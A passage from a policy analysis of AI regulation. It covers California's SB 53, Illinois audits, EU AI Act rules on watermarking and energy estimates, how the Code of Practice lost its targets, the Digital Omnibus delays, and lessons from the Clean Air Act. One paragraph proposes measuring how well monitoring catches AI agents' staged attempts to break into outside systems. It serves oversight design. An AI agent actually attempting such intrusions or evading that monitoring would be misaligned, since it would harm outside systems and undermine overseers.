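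AB 1 gives evaluators a stronger position, but the Legislature must pass it first, and Congress could suspend it by passing the Great American AI Act. The two plans could still work together. An auditor hired in December could spend 2027 finding out which logs a company keeps and which staff know what, and a state evaluator could use those findings later.

### Start now or wait for standards?

A bad audit can do more harm than no audit, because people who would be suspicious of a company's own report may trust an auditor's signature even if the auditor used poor methods. Early rules may also make those methods hard to replace, because companies build their records around what the first auditors ask for. Secrets can also leak through outside evaluators. Tougher rules may protect the companies that can most easily afford to comply. When OpenAI called in August for a stronger SB 53, an expert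 quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that this could also hinder its competitors.

Waiting has drawbacks too. At the pace of progress METR has measured, standards written now for use in 2028 would describe models much weaker than those available by then. Waiting would also slow the development of evaluation methods, because evaluators develop them mainly by doing evaluations, as METR did when its criticism led Anthropic to revise its reports.

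New York City's law weakens the argument that mature standards must come first. The city had a simple formula for measuring bias and required independent auditors. But employers decided whether the law applied to them, and city inspectors missed most of the likely violations, problems that a better formula would not have fixed.

It makes sense to start now with the checks that don't depend on an agreed level of safety. An evaluator can already compare two versions of a framework, sample logs to see whether promised monitoring was running, and confirm that tests took place before a release. Evaluators with that kind of access could also give a reasoned opinion on whether a company's safeguards are adequate, but the state shouldn't yet treat that opinion as a pass or fail. Illinois's audits take roughly this approach. The early results would show officials which promises most need a standard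 because they are too vague to check.

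## How do lawmakers choose between a firm duty and what is technically possible?

Lawmakers who hear that a duty is impossible can often keep it by relaxing one part, such as its precision, its start date or its audience. Drafters have at least seven ways to do this, and the EU used most of them in its AI Act. Each one deprives the government of a different kind of information. Lawmakers can also set a standard that nobody can yet meet and leave industry to work out how to meet it, as the US Congress did with car exhaust in 1970. That approach suits AI less well because developers often lack the measurement itself.

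### Seven ways to soften a duty

| Device | Example | Effect on what people learn |
|---|---|---|
| A qualifier such as "as far as technically feasible" | AI Act: marking AI-generated content | The duty can tighten as methods improve, but companies and regulators may dispute what is feasible |
| Permission to estimate | AI Act: energy used by general-purpose models | The regulator gets a rough figure instead of none |
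| A later start date | Illinois: audits from January 2028 | Nothing until then |
| Method left to the developer | SB 53: assessments of catastrophic risk | Results are hard to compare between companies |
| A summary | SB 53: transparency reports | Readers see the conclusions but little of the evidence |
| Confidential filing | SB 53: reports on risk from internal use | Officials may learn more, but the public learns almost nothing |
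| Detail delegated to an agency or code | AI Act: methods for measuring compute and energy | Results become comparable only once somebody writes the rules |

When lawmakers relax a reporting duty, allowing estimates usually loses the least information, because a figure that could be wrong by 30% still rules out most possibilities. California's lawmakers dropped a duty to count chatbots' conversations about suicide without first trying to allow estimates.

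Drafters often combine devices, and the drawbacks add up. Under SB 53, a developer reporting on internal use chooses its own method and sends Cal OES only a confidential summary. Each choice is defensible, but together they may leave Cal OES unable to compare two companies, and outside researchers can't help because they never see the summaries.

### "As far as technically feasible"

The AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the Act's requirement that the marking be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that companies can take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

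These words limit how good the marking must be, but a company can't use them to avoid marking altogether. The European Commission's guidelines require output to be both marked and detectable, and Conventus Law notes that a company that meets only one requirement has not complied.

Text watermarking shows why drafters wanted some flexibility, because a watermark that is reliable in an essay can be useless in a caption. One way to watermark text is to have the model secretly favour half of the available words at each step. About 50% of the words in ordinary text will be favoured ones. Suppose the share in watermarked text is 70%. A 200-word watermarked passage will then have about 140 favoured words, a number that ordinary text would reach by chance less than once in ten million passages. A ten-word watermarked passage will have about seven, and ordinary text of that length has seven or more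 about 17% of the time.

The European Commission removed some difficult cases from the duty. Its page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* exempts source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, for example. For other content, a separate code of practice gives the feasibility qualifier a definite meaning. Orrick lists two methods as mandatory under that code: digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The watermark is useful because a screenshot loses the metadata.

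Delegating the detail left companies little time to prepare. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the marking code came out on 10 June 2026 and the guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began. The EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December, but new systems had to comply from 2 August.

### Estimating energy use

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model consumes. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, cites estimates that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of global electricity demand in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. Developers often rent their chips and never see the electricity bill, so the act accepts an estimate of a model's consumption.

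A developer can make one from four numbers: the chips it used (N), the hours they ran (T), the power each chip drew with its share of the server (W), and an overhead factor for cooling and other losses (O):

energy = N × T × W × O

If 50,000 chips run for 60 days (1,440 hours), each drawing 1.2 kilowatts, and the overhead factor is 1.2, training uses about 104,000 megawatt-hours. If the data centre's owner won't disclose the overhead and it could be between 1.1 and 1.5, the total is about 95,000 to 130,000 megawatt-hours. That estimate is precise enough to tell a large training run from a small one.

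The *Model Documentation Form* in the final Code of Practice for general-purpose models lets a developer enter "N/A" if a supplier withholds information that is critical for the estimate. The developer should then state what type of information is missing. Developers normally know which chips they used and for how long, so they should rarely need this option. The "N/A" entry is new, but the previous draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), already provided for developers that couldn't make an estimate.

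The lack of a common method is a bigger weakness. Each developer describes its own, and the form requires two significant figures but no margin of error. In the example, a company that left out overhead would report 86,000 megawatt-hours, while one that included it would report 104,000 for the same work. The Commission can set common methods through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but in spring 2026 it was still gathering views on how to measure energy use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

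Few people will see the figures, because developers give them to the EU's AI Office and national authorities only on request and in confidence. The form rounds training compute to two significant figures for the AI Office, but to the nearest power of ten for national authorities. A national official therefore couldn't distinguish a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations from one trained with twice as many.

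### How the Code of Practice lost its targets

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act is a product-safety law. The Act states what companies must achieve. To explain how, it relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules from European standards bodies. No such standards existed for general-purpose models, so the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the methods. Independent experts led the drafting. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025.

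The December draft came closest to setting numerical duties. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and the other chairs proposed dozens of indicators, many with targets. Under these targets, developers would have rerun all their tests for the highest risks every six months and had independent or repeat results for half of those tests. Large developers would have spent 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and had dropped them by March.

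| Earlier requirement | What replaced it | Reason the drafters gave |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous risk assessment (November 2024) | Assessment at set milestones, and at least every six months after release (December 2024) | To assess risks when necessary and avoid needless documents |
| A report on each model that matches what the company used for its own decision (November 2024) | A report that includes the reasoning behind the decision (December 2024) | The rule was onerous and could harm internal decision-making |
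| Numerical indicators and targets (December 2024) | Some became part of the main text (March 2025) | General streamlining and simplification |
| Energy sources and estimated emissions (November 2024) | The amount of energy used in training (March 2025) | A single form that is easier to fill in |

None of these reasons is that developers couldn't make the measurement. The second reflects the chairs' fear that if a company had to hand over its internal analysis, its lawyers might insist on approving any research into serious risks before staff began it. A reporting duty could then lead companies to produce less evidence. Asking for the reasoning instead reduces this danger, but it lets a company write a tidier account for the regulator than the one its managers read.

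The chairs gave a much less specific reason for dropping the indicators. They wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results, which gives companies more freedom in how they reach them. The third draft also narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation.

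Some of the targets were rightly dropped because companies could have met them without doing better work. A company that had reproduced four out of ten tests could reach the 50% target by reproducing one more, but it could also leave two of the other six out of its report and claim four out of eight. The targets for staff time had a similar flaw. The draft compared the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities with the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety, and the company would have had considerable control over what counted as one project.

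A target of 100% is different because it amounts to a rule. One indicator would have required developers to report the uncertainty of every test they used as evidence, and a drafter can write that requirement as an ordinary sentence. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* confirms that some indicators moved into the main text in this way. The change removed a set of percentages that the AI Office could have compared across companies.

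### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, depend even more on harmonised standards. The AI Act requires these systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but a company needs a standard to know which measure of accuracy an inspector will accept and what score is good enough. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late.

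The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would have made the start of the duties depend on when standards were available. According to CMS, a law firm, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available. The duties for AI built into products such as medical devices would have started 12 months after that confirmation. The proposal also set final start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, in case the standards were not ready by then.

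Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both refused to link the start of the duties to the confirmation of standards and chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They used the Commission's two final dates, which gave companies certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed. If the Commission had been able to confirm the standards on 1 December 2026, its plan would have started the duties for stand-alone systems six months earlier than the law does.

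Parliament passed the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

Unfinished standards were the main official reason for the delay, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also cites member states' failure to set up their national authorities in time. It justifies the postponement by the risk of significantly higher costs, without claiming that companies were unable to comply. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, went further and called the original timetable practically impossible. The two views are compatible because a company can already measure the accuracy of its hiring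 software in several ways, but can't prove compliance until there is an approved test and a national authority to report to.

The rules for general-purpose models avoided this problem. The Code of Practice was about ten weeks late, but it still appeared three weeks before those duties began in August 2025. The experts could probably work faster because the Code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. Signing it does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance with the act that following a standard would.

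Fixed dates have a clear advantage over waiting for technical standards, because companies help write the standards and some would have a reason to work slowly if the duty depended on them. But legislators who have postponed a duty once can do it again. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards is continuing. If they are still unfinished in autumn 2027, the same argument for delay will apply again.

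The Omnibus softened other duties permanently. Companies that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. They must only take measures to help staff learn. An inspector can check that a company held a course, but the law doesn't require that staff learned from it. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release. The Commission will publish a voluntary template by September 2027, so companies' monitoring plans may be harder to compare.

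### Laws that demand what industry can't yet do

In technology-forcing law, legislators set a standard that industry cannot yet meet, with a deadline that pushes companies to develop a way to meet it.

The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Carmakers had no proven way to do this in mass production. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the act, argued that Congress should start from what public health required, not from what looked feasible. Carmakers risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each non-compliant car they sold.

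The law worked, but later than planned. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. By then, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had granted a one-year delay, and Congress added further delays in 1974 and 1977. The hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models, with some waivers. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

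| Condition that helped in the 1970s | Does it hold for measuring AI? |
|---|---|
| An agreed unit and test: grams per mile on a standard driving cycle | For training compute, mostly. For catastrophic risk, no |
| A few large companies that could pay for research | Yes |
| Officials who could test the product before sale | Partly. The EU can inspect models, but SB 53 gives California no such power |
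| Outside suppliers and rivals with their own solutions | Partly. Independent evaluators exist, but there are few of them |
| A test that stayed useful for years | No. Models can outgrow a capability test within months |
| Fines large enough to matter | In the EU, yes. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation |

The first condition matters most. In 1970, officials could already measure exhaust, so they could tell whether a carmaker had succeeded. A law that forced developers to invent better measurements of risk would need some way to judge those measurements. If a company reported a 0.01% chance of catastrophe when the true figure was 1%, nobody could show that the report was wrong.

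Technology-forcing could still work where evaluators know the right answer in advance. Suppose a law required that, by 2028, developers' monitoring catch at least 95% of attempts by AI agents to break into outside systems. Evaluators could stage such attempts in a closed network and count how many the monitoring caught. If it caught 59 out of 59, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attempts like those. The law would not have to specify how the monitoring worked. Real attempts might be subtler than staged ones, so evaluators would have to keep inventing new tests.

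### Who tells lawmakers what is feasible?

Developers know the most about what is technically possible, but a company may be able to do more than it offers. In 2025, while several states were debating AI bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators. CSIS compared it with eight other frameworks and found that it was the only one without security measures, such as protection for model weights. Anthropic was able to protect its weights, so a legislator who took the proposal as a full list of what was feasible would have been wrong.

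Trade associations speak for many companies, and a position that all their members can accept will tend to suit the least prepared. That may be why they called Illinois's audits unworkable although OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed them. Groups that sponsor a bill, by contrast, may underestimate the work, because they want the bill to pass and don't have to carry out the duties. Their technical explanations can still be useful, because opponents will check them.

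Expert panels have less at stake. The AI Office chose the Code's chairs partly for their lack of financial interests, and the chairs received 427 submissions before drafting and 354 on the first draft. In December 2024, they printed their reasons beside many of the changes. California's legislators did not do this for most of their cuts to SB 53, though a legislature could easily publish its reasons in the same way.

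A weakness of expert panels is that few people have the expertise, so different panels can share members. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report and a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group. Anka Reuel also worked on both documents, and the report lists two more of the Code's leaders, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, as reviewers of its draft. Agreement between California and the EU on what developers can measure is therefore less reassuring than agreement between two separate groups would be.

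Legislative and agency staff work for neither side, but they depend heavily on what others send them and often have little time. The committee's analysts, for example, presented SB 53's last major amendments six days after they were made. Staff are in a better position when the law gives them a continuing task. SB 53 does this by requiring the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year.

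### How to test a claim of infeasibility

Under the Clean Air Act, a carmaker could ask the EPA for a one-year delay, but it had to show that it had made a good-faith effort and that effective technology was not available. Congress also had the National Academy of Sciences study the question separately, so that the EPA did not have to rely on the carmakers' evidence.

Honda supplied some of the best evidence of what was technically possible. While American carmakers said they couldn't meet the 1975 limits in time, Honda built an engine that met them in EPA tests without a catalytic converter. The engine was small, so it didn't prove that a large American car could do the same, but the other companies then had to explain why they couldn't meet limits that Honda had met.

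Even when a law puts the burden of proof on companies, the regulator still needs good evidence to answer a detailed case from them. In 1972, the EPA refused the carmakers' first requests for a delay. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) because the agency had not adequately supported its prediction that the technology would be ready.

Legislators considering an AI bill could start by asking what a company means when it says it can't report something. The company may be unable to give an exact figure, meet the deadline or afford the work, or it may not want rivals to see the result. Allowing estimates would address the first objection, and allowing confidential filing would address the last. The California Chamber of Commerce was already this specific when it complained about models that other companies had modified.

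If the dispute is about what a company's records contain, someone independent has to examine them. A committee could ask the company to let two or three outside engineers, bound by a confidentiality agreement, spend a few weeks trying to produce the figure from a sample of its logs. They would report whether they succeeded, how long it took and the margin of error, but not the figure itself. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic show that a developer can give outsiders this kind of access. If the company refused, legislators would have good reason to give its objection less weight.

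Legislators can also write the test into the duty, as the EU did in its energy form, which requires a developer to give an estimate or name the type of information it lacks. If ten developers all entered "N/A" because their cloud providers wouldn't disclose how much power went to cooling, the Commission would know that it needed a rule for cloud providers.
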